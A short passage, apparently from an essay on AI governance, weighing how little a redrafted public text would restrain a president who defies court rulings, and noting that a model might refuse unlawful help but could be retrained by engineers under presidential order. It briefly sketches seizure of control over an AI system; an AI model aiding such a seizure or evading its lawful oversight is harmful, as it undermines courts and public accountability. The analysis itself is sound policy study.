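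The redraft would also do little against a president who ignored it. The president could disobey a court ruling in the trust's favour, or officials and executives could secretly agree not to enforce a clause that both disliked. A public text would at least make an open violation obvious to voters, soldiers and the company's staff, and a model that followed court rulings might refuse to help. But a president who controlled the data centres could order engineers to retrain the model, and the outcome would depend on whether they agreed.
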